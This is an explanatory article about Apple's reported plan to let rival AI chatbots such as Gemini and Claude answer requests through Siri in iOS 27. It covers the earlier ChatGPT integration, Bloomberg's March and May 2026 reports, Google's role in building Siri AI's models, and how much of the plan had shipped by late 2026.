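# Apple's plan to open Siri to rival AI chatbots in iOS 27

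## What was Siri's link with ChatGPT before the 2026 report?

Siri is Apple's built-in assistant for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. Users speak or type a request, such as setting an alarm or finding out how to schedule an email, and Siri carries it out or answers. Siri is part of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, and of the iPad and Mac equivalents, iPadOS and macOS. Since December 2024, Siri has also been able to pass some requests to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

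On March 26, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Apple planned to extend this arrangement to other companies' AI models or chatbots. According to MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri*, someone with Google's Gemini app or Anthropic's Claude app on their iPhone could send questions to those chatbots through Siri, much as people already did with ChatGPT. The change was due in iOS 27, in the autumn of 2026.

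### Apple Intelligence and the yearly cycle

Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for the generative AI features in its operating systems, which write, summarize, make pictures or interpret loosely worded requests. Apple (2024) introduced it on June 10, 2024 with a set of writing tools, an image maker called Image Playground and a version of Siri that could follow a conversation from one request to the next. Apple's own models do most of this work. Many of them run on the device, and heavier requests go to Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple designed so that it cannot keep or read the data. ChatGPT, by contrast, was another company's model running on outside servers, and Apple's software used it only for particular jobs.

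In December 2024, the features required an iPhone 15 Pro, any iPhone 16, or an iPad or Mac with a recent enough chip. The standard iPhone 15 had Siri but no link to ChatGPT.

Apple previews its operating systems every June at WWDC, its developer conference. Developers can install a beta, an unfinished version for testing, on the same day. A public beta follows about a month later and the finished version arrives in autumn. The 2025 round went like this: Apple (2025) announced new features on June 9 and promised a public beta for July, and Apple (2025) released the features on September 15 with iOS 26. (iOS 26 came directly after iOS 18, because Apple had switched to numbering its systems by year.)

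Apple also uses "beta" for features it releases to the general public. It did so with Apple Intelligence in 2024 and again with Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant it presented in June 2026 and promised to users "as a beta" later that year (Apple, 2026). The features Apple shows in June don't always arrive in September. SiliconANGLE's *Apple brings ChatGPT integration to iPhone, iPad and Mac* (2024) reported that the first Apple Intelligence features reached the public in late October 2024. ChatGPT followed on December 11, in iOS 18.2.

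### The deal of June 2024

Apple and OpenAI announced their partnership at the WWDC where Apple introduced Apple Intelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sat in the audience while Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, called OpenAI the "pioneer and market leader" in AI. Bloomberg's *Apple-OpenAI Alliance Frays, Setting Up Possible Legal Fight* (2026) reports that, according to people with knowledge of the decision, Apple already had doubts about ChatGPT's privacy standards but felt it had no choice because its own generative features were far from ready.

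The terms for users were public from the first day, and OpenAI (2024) set them out in almost the same words as Apple. Anyone with a supported device could use ChatGPT through Siri for free and without an account. The model behind it was GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship. People who paid for ChatGPT could connect their account and use their paid features from inside Apple's software, though OpenAI's ordinary data policies then applied to them. Free accounts could connect too, and so could most business and university ones, according to OpenAI's *What is Apple Intelligence?*

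Free users had a daily limit on ChatGPT's more advanced capabilities, according to *Everything Your iPhone Can Do With ChatGPT*, MacRumors' guide to iOS 18.2. Once they reached it, the system switched to a "basic mode" until 24 hours had passed. MacRumors guessed that this mode used a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, and noticed little difference in everyday use.

Apple and OpenAI did not publish the terms of their arrangement, so what outsiders know comes mostly from people who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. Three days after the announcement, Bloomberg reporter Gurman (2024) wrote in *Apple isn't paying OpenAI to use ChatGPT* that Apple was paying OpenAI nothing and that the arrangement was not exclusive. Apple believed that putting OpenAI's brand and technology on hundreds of millions of devices was worth at least as much as cash.

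OpenAI covered the running costs, which rose slightly with every question from an iPhone because it had to pay Microsoft to host ChatGPT on Microsoft's cloud computers. In return, OpenAI could hope to turn free users into subscribers paying $20 a month or more. Bloomberg reported in 2026 that the agreement let iPhone users subscribe to ChatGPT from the iOS settings menu, and that Apple kept a portion of the revenue from subscriptions sold through its platforms. No other money changed hands between Apple and OpenAI, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI preparing ‘legal action’ against Apple over Siri partnership*. Neither outlet said how large Apple's share was.

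So OpenAI's costs grew with every request, while its income depended on people upgrading, which was a reasonable bet if they did. By September 2026 OpenAI was arguing in court that the Siri link had "dramatically underperformed", according to AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026).

### How a request reached ChatGPT

Apple calls the link the ChatGPT extension, and it was off until the user turned it on in Settings. In iOS 18.2, the switch was under the heading "Extensions", which had no other entries. iDrop News' *iOS 27 May Let You Choose Your Own ‘Siri Replacement’* points out that the user didn't need the ChatGPT app because Apple had built the connection into the operating system.

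Suppose someone has switched the extension on, has a long document open on their iPhone, and asks Siri a question about it. Combining the account in Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* with what MacRumors saw on the phone, the request went through these steps:

1. Siri's software checked whether the user had explicitly asked for ChatGPT. Here the user hadn't.
2. The software then estimated whether ChatGPT might have a useful answer.
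3. If so, Siri asked the user whether to involve ChatGPT. For something on the screen, Siri offered to send a screenshot, or the full content as a file if the document was long.
4. Once the user agreed, Siri sent the question and the attachment to ChatGPT, along with a few details such as the language and the type of device.
5. ChatGPT's reply came back and Siri displayed it, without the user having to open another app.

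If the user declined at step 3, nothing went to OpenAI.

Step 2 mattered most for OpenAI because it determined how often ChatGPT came up, and Apple controlled it. Apple wrote that the software looked at whether ChatGPT "might have useful results", while press accounts usually describe the test as whether Siri could handle the question. These tests can give different results, since Siri may have its own answer to a question that ChatGPT would answer better. It isn't clear from Apple's description what happened in those cases.

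A user could skip the estimate by asking for ChatGPT by name. Apple's example, "Ask ChatGPT to write a poem", went to ChatGPT without a confirmation question. Siri still asked before sending photos or files, according to OpenAI's *Apple Intelligence* help page on Siri. Users could also turn off confirmations in Settings. Siri then passed on requests that didn't mention ChatGPT without asking, but still asked before sending files.

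Users could do more with the link if they asked for ChatGPT by name. MacRumors found that this allowed uses that Siri's own suggestions tended to miss, such as having OpenAI's image generator, Dall-E, draw a picture from a description. Naming ChatGPT may also have been the only dependable way to reach it. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that users often had to say or type the word "ChatGPT" to get a result from OpenAI. That report relied on people close to a dispute in which OpenAI was preparing possible legal action against Apple, so it should be read with some caution. Still, any iPhone owner could observe the behavior, and Apple has since made naming ChatGPT compulsory for some users. In iOS 27, people who use Siri AI must ask for ChatGPT before any prompt, photo or file goes to it, according to the current edition of Apple's *iPhone User Guide*. OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple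 Intelligence* gives the same instruction.

ChatGPT's reply was plainer in Siri than in OpenAI's own app. Bloomberg described it as appearing in a small window with limited information. The user could scroll through the reply, copy it, or tell Siri to save it to the Notes app. Saving was useful for people without an account, because only those who had signed in could find the exchange later in their ChatGPT history.

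### Beyond Siri

ChatGPT was also available in several other parts of Apple's software. iOS 18.2 added it to Writing Tools, the menu for rewriting and proofreading that appears wherever people type. Apple's own models did the rewriting, while ChatGPT powered Compose, an option that produced new text from a description. Compose could also make images to go with the text (Apple, 2024). Users could give ChatGPT a file or photo to work from or, in Notes, a selected passage or the whole note.

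The same update added ChatGPT to visual intelligence, Apple's name for searching with the camera. iPhone 16 owners could hold down the Camera Control button, point the phone at something and tap "Ask" to have ChatGPT explain what the camera was showing. Apple's example was a complicated diagram from class notes. Owners could also type a follow-up question.

iOS 26 widened the link in September 2025. Visual intelligence now covered whatever was on the iPhone's screen, so a user could press the screenshot buttons and put a question to ChatGPT about the result. Image Playground gained styles that ChatGPT produced, such as watercolor and oil painting, plus an "Any Style" option for people with something specific in mind. Apple had drawn Image Playground's pictures on the device when it introduced the app; for the new styles, the user's description or photo went to ChatGPT.

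The Shortcuts app, which people use to chain actions into small automations, also gained the option to include an AI model as a step. The iOS 26 edition of Apple's *iPhone User Guide* lists three models: the one on the device, the larger one on Private Cloud Compute, and an "Extension Model". ChatGPT was the only extension model, but Apple gave the category a general name, as it had in the settings menu.

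### What ChatGPT could not do from inside Siri

In all of these places, ChatGPT could receive and return content but could not operate the phone. If a user asked it through Siri to plan a week of dinners, it could write the plan, but Siri or the user had to add the dinners to the calendar. Shortcuts came closest to an exception, because ChatGPT's reply could feed into the next action. But the user had set up the sequence of actions beforehand, and ChatGPT could only complete its own step.

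ChatGPT also could not search the user's data. Apple's usual example of a personal request is "When is Mom's flight landing?", which requires finding the flight in old messages or emails. ChatGPT received only the words of the request and whatever the user had agreed to attach, so it could not find the flight.

Apple had reserved both abilities for Siri itself, but Siri didn't have them yet either. At WWDC in 2024, Apple said that Siri would draw on personal information and take hundreds of new actions in and across apps. When ChatGPT arrived in December, Apple still said these features would come "in the months to come". In May 2026, Apple settled a class action for $250 million over its advertising of the new Siri features, and Bloomberg noted that some of them had still not been released. For about a year and a half, the most capable AI available through Siri could discuss people's documents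 and photos but could not do anything with their apps.

The extension also works only where OpenAI offers ChatGPT, which excludes China, one of Apple's largest markets. iPhone users in the European Union couldn't use ChatGPT in Siri until Apple Intelligence became available there in the spring of 2025. Siri offered no other chatbot in any region, so anyone who preferred Gemini or Claude had to open that company's app.

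## What did Bloomberg report in March and May 2026?

On March 26, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that Apple was developing tools that would let chatbot apps from the App Store answer requests inside Siri, through a system called Extensions. The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted the full report as *Apple plans to open up Siri to rival AI assistants* (2026).

The connection would come with the provider's own app, unlike the built-in ChatGPT link. Gurman wrote that this would remove the need for "one-off integration deals" and let Apple add services more quickly.

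Someone with the Claude app on their iPhone would switch Claude on from a list of services in the Apple Intelligence and Siri section of Settings. The same menu would link to a new section of the App Store with more services. Once Claude was on, they could send it questions from within Siri, naming the service each time. Tom's Guide's *Beyond ChatGPT* points out that this was not very different from asking Siri for ChatGPT by name.

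iPads and Macs would get the same menu. The chatbots would also work with a separate Siri app that Apple was preparing, and with "other features" of Apple Intelligence that Gurman didn't name. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Rumored to Feature All-New Siri App With 'Extensions' Feature* (2026) describes the planned app as much like the ChatGPT or Claude app, with typed and spoken requests and a record of past conversations. It also quotes Gurman's newsletter of March 29, in which he called the App Store section "a marketplace of sorts for third-party AI integrations".

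An installed chatbot would work in Siri only if its provider had added support to the app, so Gemini would answer there only if Google did so. Gurman distinguished this from Google's role in supplying models for the rebuilt Siri. Shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell to their low for the day after the report and closed down 3.4%, while Apple's barely moved. It's hard to say how much of that fall was due to the Siri news. Gurman wrote only that it "initially weighed" on the shares, and Extensions would, if anything, have given Gemini another way to reach iPhone users.

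He also reported that Apple planned to announce its new software at WWDC on June 8, but that the features could change before then or arrive late.

### What the March report left open

The biggest gap was that Gurman wrote it was unclear whether Apple would let any AI app into Siri or set up a specific approval process. He listed five more AI services with apps on Apple's platforms: Perplexity, Amazon's Alexa, Meta AI, xAI's Grok and Microsoft's Copilot.

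Apple reviews every app before it enters the App Store, so all five had already passed one check. A second check would give Apple a say over which rivals could answer inside Siri. That might matter a good deal to a company like xAI, which had sued Apple in 2025 over the partnership with OpenAI. Gurman reported that Apple could add services without "entering business discussions", but this doesn't rule out an approval step. The App Store has one even though Apple doesn't negotiate individually with developers.

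He also didn't say whether ChatGPT would keep its built-in connection to Siri or have to connect through its app like other chatbots.

It was also unclear how much the chatbots would be able to do. Gurman quoted settings text from test software that described "agents from installed apps" working with Siri. In AI, "agent" usually means software that carries out tasks and doesn't only answer questions. But the only use Gurman described was sending queries to a chatbot, so the word is weak evidence that the chatbots would do more than that.

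### What was new on May 5

Less than six weeks later, Gurman reported that users would also be able to choose outside models for generating and editing text and images. The Star's *Apple to let users choose rival AI models across its iOS 27* (2026), another full reprint, names Writing Tools and Image Playground among the features. ChatGPT already worked in both, so it would face competition there too. The March report had mentioned "other features" without naming them.

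In March, Bloomberg had mentioned Google and Anthropic only as examples of possible providers. In May, Gurman wrote that Apple had been testing integrations internally with at least those two. That made them the most likely to arrive early, although the tests did not commit either company to taking part, and providers still had to opt in by adding support to their apps.

Users could choose a different voice for each source, so Apple's own system might answer in one voice and Claude in another. Apple also planned to tell people that it wasn't responsible for what outside models produced. It would keep offering its own models alongside them.

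The two reports differ slightly on how a user would pick a service. Bloomberg reported in March that users would name one for each query, but in May that they would select in Settings which services they wanted "to power Apple Intelligence features". Perhaps the first method applied to Siri and the second to writing and images, or perhaps Settings only determined which services were available. The settings text in the May report described using outside AI "on demand", which fits the second reading a little better. Gurman didn't clarify this or return to the question of approval.

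### Where the information came from

In both reports, Gurman relied on people "with knowledge of the matter" who asked not to be named, in March because Apple hadn't announced the plans and in May because the plans were private. He didn't say how many people he had spoken to or whether they worked at Apple.

An Apple spokesperson declined to comment both times. Apple also didn't immediately respond to Reuters in March, according to The Star's *Apple plans to open Siri to rival AI services, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). This doesn't indicate whether the reports are accurate, since companies may decline to comment on true and false stories alike.

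The settings text is better evidence because it came from test versions of the operating systems and suggests that Apple had already written an explanation for users. The text referred to "agents" in the March report and "generative AI capabilities" in the May report. Apple may have rewritten it in between, or Gurman may have quoted two different screens. The public could not check the text before the first developer beta in June, and companies sometimes remove features from test software.

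### What other outlets added

Some secondhand accounts of these reports made the plan sound more settled than it was. Skila AI's *Apple Just Ended ChatGPT's Siri Monopoly* (2026) said Apple would open Siri to "seven different AI companies". The article got that number by adding Gurman's two examples to his list of five other apps, and it omitted his warning that Apple might not admit them all. It also said Apple would collect 30% of every AI subscription, but Gurman wrote that Apple could take "a slice" of subscription revenue and gave no percentage. Tom's Guide also listed the apps but included the warning.

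Thurrott's *Now Apple Plans to Open Up Siri to Third-Party AI* said that chatbot makers could "simply add" the capability through a new Extensions API, an interface that lets one piece of software use another. Gurman had mentioned new tools, which may well have meant an API, but he hadn't said that adding support would be simple or open to everyone. The article also attributed to him the claim that Apple would announce Extensions at WWDC, but left out the caution about changes and delays.

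MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) stays closer to the original, but it says users could set an outside service as "the default" for features such as Writing Tools. Gurman did not use the word "default." A default service would handle requests without the user naming it, which is a bigger change than having several chatbots to call on. The article also says users could choose "any" provider that adds support, which assumes an answer to the approval question.

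Other outlets also described the voices differently. Gurman hadn't said who would supply them or why Apple wanted them. MacRumors said they would come from the outside services and make clear which assistant was answering. 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 will let you choose between Gemini, Claude, and more* called them "custom voices".

### Earlier signs

When Apple announced the ChatGPT deal at its June 2024 keynote, it also mentioned plans to bring in other models but didn't name Gemini, according to Engadget. Apple's Craig Federighi named Gemini in an interview later that day. He said that people might prefer one model for creative writing and another for coding, and that Apple wanted to let them "bring a model of their choice", but that he had "nothing to announce right now" (Miller, 2024, *Craig Federighi says Apple hopes to add Google Gemini*). Gurman wrote in his March report that Apple had said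 in 2024 it was working on Gemini integration, which is firmer than what Federighi said in that interview.

Gurman also reported that Apple had compared several chatbots before it chose ChatGPT, and that its AI chief at the time, John Giannandrea, had doubted that OpenAI would last and favored a deal with Google. He added that Apple had also imagined Siri connecting to specialized chatbots, such as one for doctors.

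Apple seemed close to adding Gemini in early 2025. The researcher Aaron Perris noticed that an update Apple sent out alongside a beta of iOS 18.4 listed "Google" next to "OpenAI" as an outside model. 9to5Mac's *Apple preparing Google Gemini integration with Apple Intelligence* treated this as near confirmation that Gemini would arrive soon. In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, testified at an antitrust trial that he had discussed adding Gemini to Apple's software with Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, in 2024. *Google hopes to reach Gemini deal with Apple this year* (Godoy, 2025) reported that there was no agreement yet, but that Pichai hoped for one by the middle of 2025.

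Apple had not added Gemini to Siri by mid-2025. On September 30, Apple's lawyers told a court that it was "widely known that Apple intends to partner with other generative AI chatbots", according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Denies Harming Musk’s xAI by Teaming Up With OpenAI* (2025). Apple was defending itself against xAI's suit, so it had a reason to stress the point. A month later, Cook told CNBC, "Our intention is to integrate with more people over time." Daring Fireball's *Tim Cook Says Next-Gen Siri Still on Pace for ‘Next Year’* (2025) did not treat this as news, since ChatGPT was still the only partner sixteen months after Federighi's remark.

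A more concrete sign came on February 6, 2026, when Bloomberg Law's *Apple Plans to Allow Outside Voice-Controlled Chatbots in Cars* (2026) reported that Apple would allow other companies' voice chatbots in CarPlay, its software for car screens. Siri had been CarPlay's only voice assistant.

By March 2026, it was no surprise to anyone following Apple that the company wanted more chatbots in Siri. But Pichai, Cook and Apple's lawyers had all talked about partners, which suggests one agreement at a time. Federighi's phrase "model of their choice" was closer to the general system Gurman described, which providers could join through their apps. The failed expectations of 2025 were also a reason for caution about the new report, because they too had rested partly on text in Apple's unfinished software.

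The table lists the main claims from the two reports, with a way to check each one.

| Claim | Reported | What would confirm it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot apps from the App Store can answer requests inside Siri | March 26 | Siri in iOS 27 passes a request to an installed app such as Claude or Gemini and shows the reply |
| Users choose which services work in Siri | March 26 | The Apple Intelligence and Siri settings contain switches for several providers |
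| The system covers iPhone, iPad and Mac | March 26 | iOS 27, iPadOS 27 and macOS 27 all include it |
| The chatbots also work with a new Siri app | March 26 | Apple releases the app, and users can reach outside chatbots from it |
| Providers can join without individual deals | March 26 | Apple gives developers general tools for adding support |
| Apple presents its new software on June 8, with Extensions expected but not certain | March 26 | Apple announces Extensions at WWDC |
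| The App Store gets a section for compatible AI apps | March 26 and May 5 | The section appears in the App Store |
| Outside models can generate and edit text and images | May 5 | Writing Tools and Image Playground offer providers besides OpenAI |
| Users can give outside models a different voice from Siri's | May 5 | Siri's settings include a separate voice for outside models |
| The changes arrive in autumn 2026 | May 5 | The finished versions released that autumn contain them |

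## How can Gemini both power Siri and compete with it?

Google uses the name Gemini for two things. One is a family of AI models that Google and other companies build products on. The other is Google's chatbot, which runs on those models and competes with ChatGPT and Siri. 9to5Mac's *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* partly blames Google for the confusion, because the company often drops the word "Assistant" from the chatbot's name.

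Apple's agreement with Google covers the models behind Siri AI, which Apple developed using Gemini technology. Everyone who uses Siri AI relies on these models. The Gemini chatbot would be an option in Extensions, like Claude and ChatGPT, and people could skip it without losing any Siri AI features.

If someone just asks Siri on their iPhone whether a heat pump or a gas boiler would be cheaper to run in a small house, Siri AI answers under Siri's name. Apple's software picks one of Apple's models, which may run on the phone, on Apple's servers or, for the hardest requests, on machines in Google's data centers that run Apple's software.

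If Extensions works as Bloomberg described it, a person can ask Siri to pass a question to Gemini, Google's chatbot. Google's service then writes the answer on Google's servers, and Siri shows it as Gemini's. The person would get much the same answer by opening the Gemini app. A question that Siri answers itself might also end up in a Google data center, but the person is using a Google product only when the Gemini chatbot answers.

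Siri's hardest questions go to Apple's largest model, which Google hosts but does not offer as its own service. Techlicious confused Gemini's role in Siri with its role as a rival chatbot when it wrote that those questions "would go to Google by default" and that Extensions would change which AI answered them. The article also treated Extensions as a feature that users would definitely get.

### How Apple came to use Google's models

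Apple promised a more capable Siri in June 2024, as part of iOS 18, and later postponed it to 2026. Mike Rockwell, who leads Siri engineering, gave a reason for the delay at a press talk after the June 2026 keynote, according to TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that’s profoundly more capable'* (2026). He said his team had a first version working in 2025, as an incremental upgrade to the old Siri, but decided it didn't deliver the experience they wanted and rebuilt Siri from the ground up. TechRadar couldn't tell whether Apple also decided then that it needed Google.

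Apple's own server model was well behind by then. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) ran standard AI tests on the model Apple used before Siri AI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which topped the public leaderboard used for comparison, was ahead by 16.7% to 22.8%, depending on how Apple's model was prompted.

Apple evaluated models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 2025, according to *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*. Bloomberg reported in autumn 2025 that Google had beaten Anthropic, and 9to5Mac noted that the deciding factor was reportedly price, not the quality of the models. Anthropic would have cost Apple $1.5 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year*, a CNET article reposted by APH Networks.

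Bloomberg put Apple's payment to Google for powering the new Siri at about $1 billion a year. MacRumors' *Here's How Much Apple is Paying Google to Power the New Siri* (2025) compares this with the $20 billion that Google paid Apple in 2022 to be the default search engine on Apple's devices. If the reported price is right, Google still pays Apple far more than Apple pays Google.

Google (2026) and Apple confirmed the agreement in a joint statement on January 12, 2026, announcing a "multi-year collaboration" under which Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". They wrote that Apple had found Google's technology to be "the most capable foundation" for its models, whereas Bloomberg reported that Apple chose Google because it was cheaper. Both reasons may be true, but a company is unlikely to announce that it chose a partner on price.

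The statement gave no price, and Apple declined to discuss the terms with CNBC, as Daring Fireball (2026) noted. The $1 billion figure, which came from anonymous sources, is therefore still unconfirmed. According to *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, the Financial Times described the deal as a cloud-computing contract rather than a license. If so, the cost might depend on how much computing Apple uses.

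The agreement did not end the delays. Apple had aimed to release the first of the new features in March 2026 with iOS 26.4, but in February Bloomberg reported that some would slip to iOS 26.5 in May or even to iOS 27. According to KNTS, in *Apple Delays Gemini-Powered Siri Features Beyond iOS 26.4*, the two features most at risk were searching the user's personal data and controlling apps by voice. Both appeared in June 2026 as part of Siri AI, two years after Apple first promised them. When Bloomberg reported on Extensions in March, Apple had a supplier for its new assistant but had not yet shown the assistant outside the company.

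### Which models Siri AI uses

Siri AI uses five models that Apple calls the third generation of Apple Foundation Models, or AFM. Apple described them on its research site on the day of the keynote. A model's size is usually given in parameters, the numbers it learns during training.

| Model | Size | Where it runs | Main uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion parameters | On the device | Text and image understanding |
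| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active at a time | On newer, more powerful devices | Expressive voices, dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Not published | Apple's servers | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Not published | Apple's servers | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Not published | NVIDIA chips in Google's data centers | Complex reasoning, multi-step tasks with tools |

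Apple counts all three server models as part of Private Cloud Compute, including the one in Google's data centers.

A 20-billion-parameter model would normally take up too much of a phone's memory. Apple keeps the full model in flash storage, where the phone also keeps photos and apps, and loads only the parts that suit the request. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) found that Apple's model and its safety filters held about 2 GiB of memory on a Mac, while a comparable open model held about 15 GiB.

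Even so, many iPhones can't run it. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence gets a second shot with help from Google and Nvidia* (2026) reports that it needs an iPhone 17 Pro or an iPhone Air, and that the standard iPhone 17 has too little memory. Other supported phones send more of the work to the servers, which takes longer.

Software called the System Orchestrator routes each request. For the heat pump question, the phone first turns the speech into text. The orchestrator then builds a prompt, the full set of instructions and information that a model receives, and selects a model. It can add what is on the screen or search an index of the user's messages, mail and files, though this question needs neither. A question about current energy prices would also draw on the World Knowledge Service, which Apple uses instead of Google Search. Federighi described most of this at the same press talk, which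 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* transcribed.

Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said the aim is to send each request to the model with "the best response at the lowest latency", meaning the shortest wait. One of the smaller models will therefore often answer ordinary Siri questions.

### What "built with Google" means

Federighi told reporters that "the amount of the Google Assistant we use is none". He meant that Siri AI contains no code from the Gemini app, doesn't use Google Search as its source of knowledge, and uses none of the models Google offers to customers. That rules out Siri being the Gemini chatbot under another name, but Apple's models could still be modified versions of Google's.

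Subramanya said that Apple trained the first four models in the table on "proprietary data" and refined them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", Google's most capable ones. This resembles distillation, a common technique in which a smaller model learns from a larger model's answers. MacRumors concluded in *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) that Google's contribution was distillation and "not a wholesale adoption of Gemini".

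Other evidence suggests that Google contributed more than that. Federighi's diagram, which TechRadar reproduced, marked every model as a joint development with Google. Apple wrote on its research site that all the models "shared a common initial foundation" before it specialized them, but didn't say who made that foundation. The phrase "based on Google's Gemini models" in the January statement suggests that Google did. According to 9to5Mac, Macworld's Jason Cross thinks the four smaller models are custom versions of Gemini, and that AFM 3 Cloud Pro is essentially Google's standard model with different training data.

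In October 2026, Simon looked for signs of Google's work in Apple's models without opening Apple's files. He found one in the tokenizer, the part that splits text into pieces before the model reads it. Apple's larger on-device model uses the same vocabulary of 262,144 pieces as Gemma 3, a model that Google publishes openly. This is good evidence that Apple built on Google's work, but a company can use another's tokenizer and still train its own model from scratch. Google's part was probably bigger than Federighi's "none" might suggest to a casual listener, but how much of Gemini remains in the finished models is not publicly known.

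### Model size and data centers

Press accounts often describe Siri AI as running on a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, a figure from Bloomberg's November 2025 report. Neowin's *Apple to pay $1 billion per year* compares it with 150 billion for the server model Apple was using at the time, which would make the new model eight times as large. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* attributes the 1.2 trillion figure to Bloomberg, while The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* states it as fact.

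Apple has published sizes only for the two on-device models, and its joint statement with Google included none. If the figure is accurate, it most likely describes AFM 3 Cloud Pro. But the figure dates from before the companies finished negotiating, and at least one other detail in the same report later changed.

Bloomberg had expected the Google model to run on Apple's own servers. The January statement seemed to confirm this, since it promised that Apple Intelligence would "continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute". In June, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that Private Cloud Compute was being extended to Google's data centers, the first outside Apple's own. The January wording was still correct, but only because Private Cloud Compute now included data centers that weren't Apple's.

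Google Cloud and NVIDIA both confirmed the arrangement and said it uses NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Reports that Siri AI uses Google's data centers are therefore right about its most demanding requests, but not all requests go there. Apple still runs its own servers alongside Google's, and InfoQ (2026) called the change "an expansion, not a migration". Apple also controls the software on the Google machines, and its devices will connect only to software that Apple has approved.

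### Why Apple might still want rivals in Siri

Licensing a strong model did not make Siri AI as good as the best chatbots. Subramanya rated AFM 3 Cloud Pro as "similar" in quality to Google's top models, according to *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (Welch, 2026), but the results Apple published in June compare Apple's models only with each other, so they don't test this. Apple's graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7% of text prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 8.7%, and they were roughly 10% more satisfied with Cloud Pro than with AFM 3 Cloud.

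People who tried Siri AI were less impressed. The Next Web reported that Gurman tested the beta in June and found it about as good as the leading chatbots had been six months earlier. He found that it couldn't handle advanced work such as research, programming or data analysis. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, a September review of the finished software, Viticci (2026) couldn't see Siri AI replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple question. Outside chatbots would let Apple's customers do advanced work from Siri without Apple having to catch up first.

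Rival chatbots could also save Apple some computing. Apple limits daily use of some features, including image generation, because they "rely on powerful server models", according to its June announcement (Apple, 2026). When Siri passes a request to ChatGPT, OpenAI pays to generate the answer.

Depending on one supplier is also a risk for Apple, especially when that supplier makes the rival Android system. 9to5Google's *How the new Siri AI compares to existing Gemini features on Android* (2026) matches Siri AI's main abilities with those Google already offers on Android phones. If Google raised its price or kept its best work for Android, Apple would be better off if its customers were already used to having other models in Siri. Adding Claude would help with this in a way that adding Google's own Gemini chatbot wouldn't.

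Apple's reasons for holding back have more to do with its own product. The Next Web suggested that offering a choice of models in June would have undercut Apple's message that its own AI had finally arrived. Apple has not said this, but it fits with how Federighi talks about Siri. In 2025 he dismissed the idea of a "bolted-on" chatbot. Asked a year later what had changed, he said that Apple saw Siri as "an integral but conversational tool" and not as a separate chatbot. Outside chatbots that users call by name are much closer to what he had dismissed.

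Siri AI is also most useful for tasks that depend on personal information, which an outside chatbot may not have. In Apple's keynote demonstration, a presenter asked it to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri AI suggested dishes from the two countries, found a mention of coconut cookies in the presenter's old messages, and drafted an invitation to a group chat. A chatbot that received only the request could have suggested the dishes but wouldn't have known about the cookies. Viticci thought little of the models but considered this access to apps and personal information an advantage no other company could match. If people get used to asking for Claude or Gemini by name, they may never find out that Siri can do these things.

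## Did Apple open Siri to other chatbots in iOS 27?

Apple had not opened Siri to other chatbots by late November 2026. It released iOS 27 in September and a large update in October, but ChatGPT was still the only outside chatbot people could use through Siri. Apple had not announced Extensions, the system Bloomberg had reported, but there is good evidence that Apple built much of it.

### The June keynote

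Apple spent nearly all of its WWDC keynote on June 8 on Siri AI. The Next Web reported that Extensions did not appear in any slide, demonstration or press release. Apple (2026) didn't mention ChatGPT in its Siri AI announcement either, although it was keeping the ChatGPT integration in iOS 27. Two years earlier, Apple had praised OpenAI onstage.

The omission surprised people who had followed Bloomberg's reports. Pritchard (2026), in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*, called support for other chatbots "one very important feature still missing from iOS 27". Gurman had been right about much else, including the separate Siri app, which syncs conversations across devices through iCloud.

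Shortly before the keynote, Gurman had also reported that people would switch between chatbots in a view called "Search or Ask", which Apple had tested with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The first developer beta, released on the day of the keynote, had a similar menu. In the Siri app, users could hold a finger on the text field, tap "Ask…" and choose between Siri and ChatGPT, according to *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026). Siri AI answered unless they switched.

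Seven weeks later, the menu still had only those two entries. 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 will bring five new features not yet announced, per rumors* (2026) compared Gurman's predictions with the beta at the end of July and found no option for Claude or Gemini in Siri or in the text and image tools. The article guessed that Siri and those tools would gain new chatbots at the same time.

The menu doesn't prove that more chatbots are coming, because Apple could have built a menu with two entries for ChatGPT alone. But Gurman described the menu before the public could see it, which makes the rest of his account more believable.

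### What Apple built but left switched off

In mid-June, Gurman reported in his newsletter that Apple had built a settings panel for Extensions and a matching section of the App Store but had left both switched off, according to MacRumors' *These Three Unannounced iOS 27 and watchOS 27 Features Are Still Coming* (2026). Apple employees had been using the feature on their own devices for months. Gurman had "no doubt" that it would reach the public eventually. He also wrote that the list of chatbots would "get longer in the future", according to Engadget's *Apple reportedly has three more iOS 27 features coming in the fall*.

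The other two unannounced features were a customizable Camera app and a new watch face. Gurman expected Apple to introduce them alongside the iPhone 18 Pro and new Apple Watch models. Extensions wasn't obviously tied to a new product, so its absence is harder to explain.

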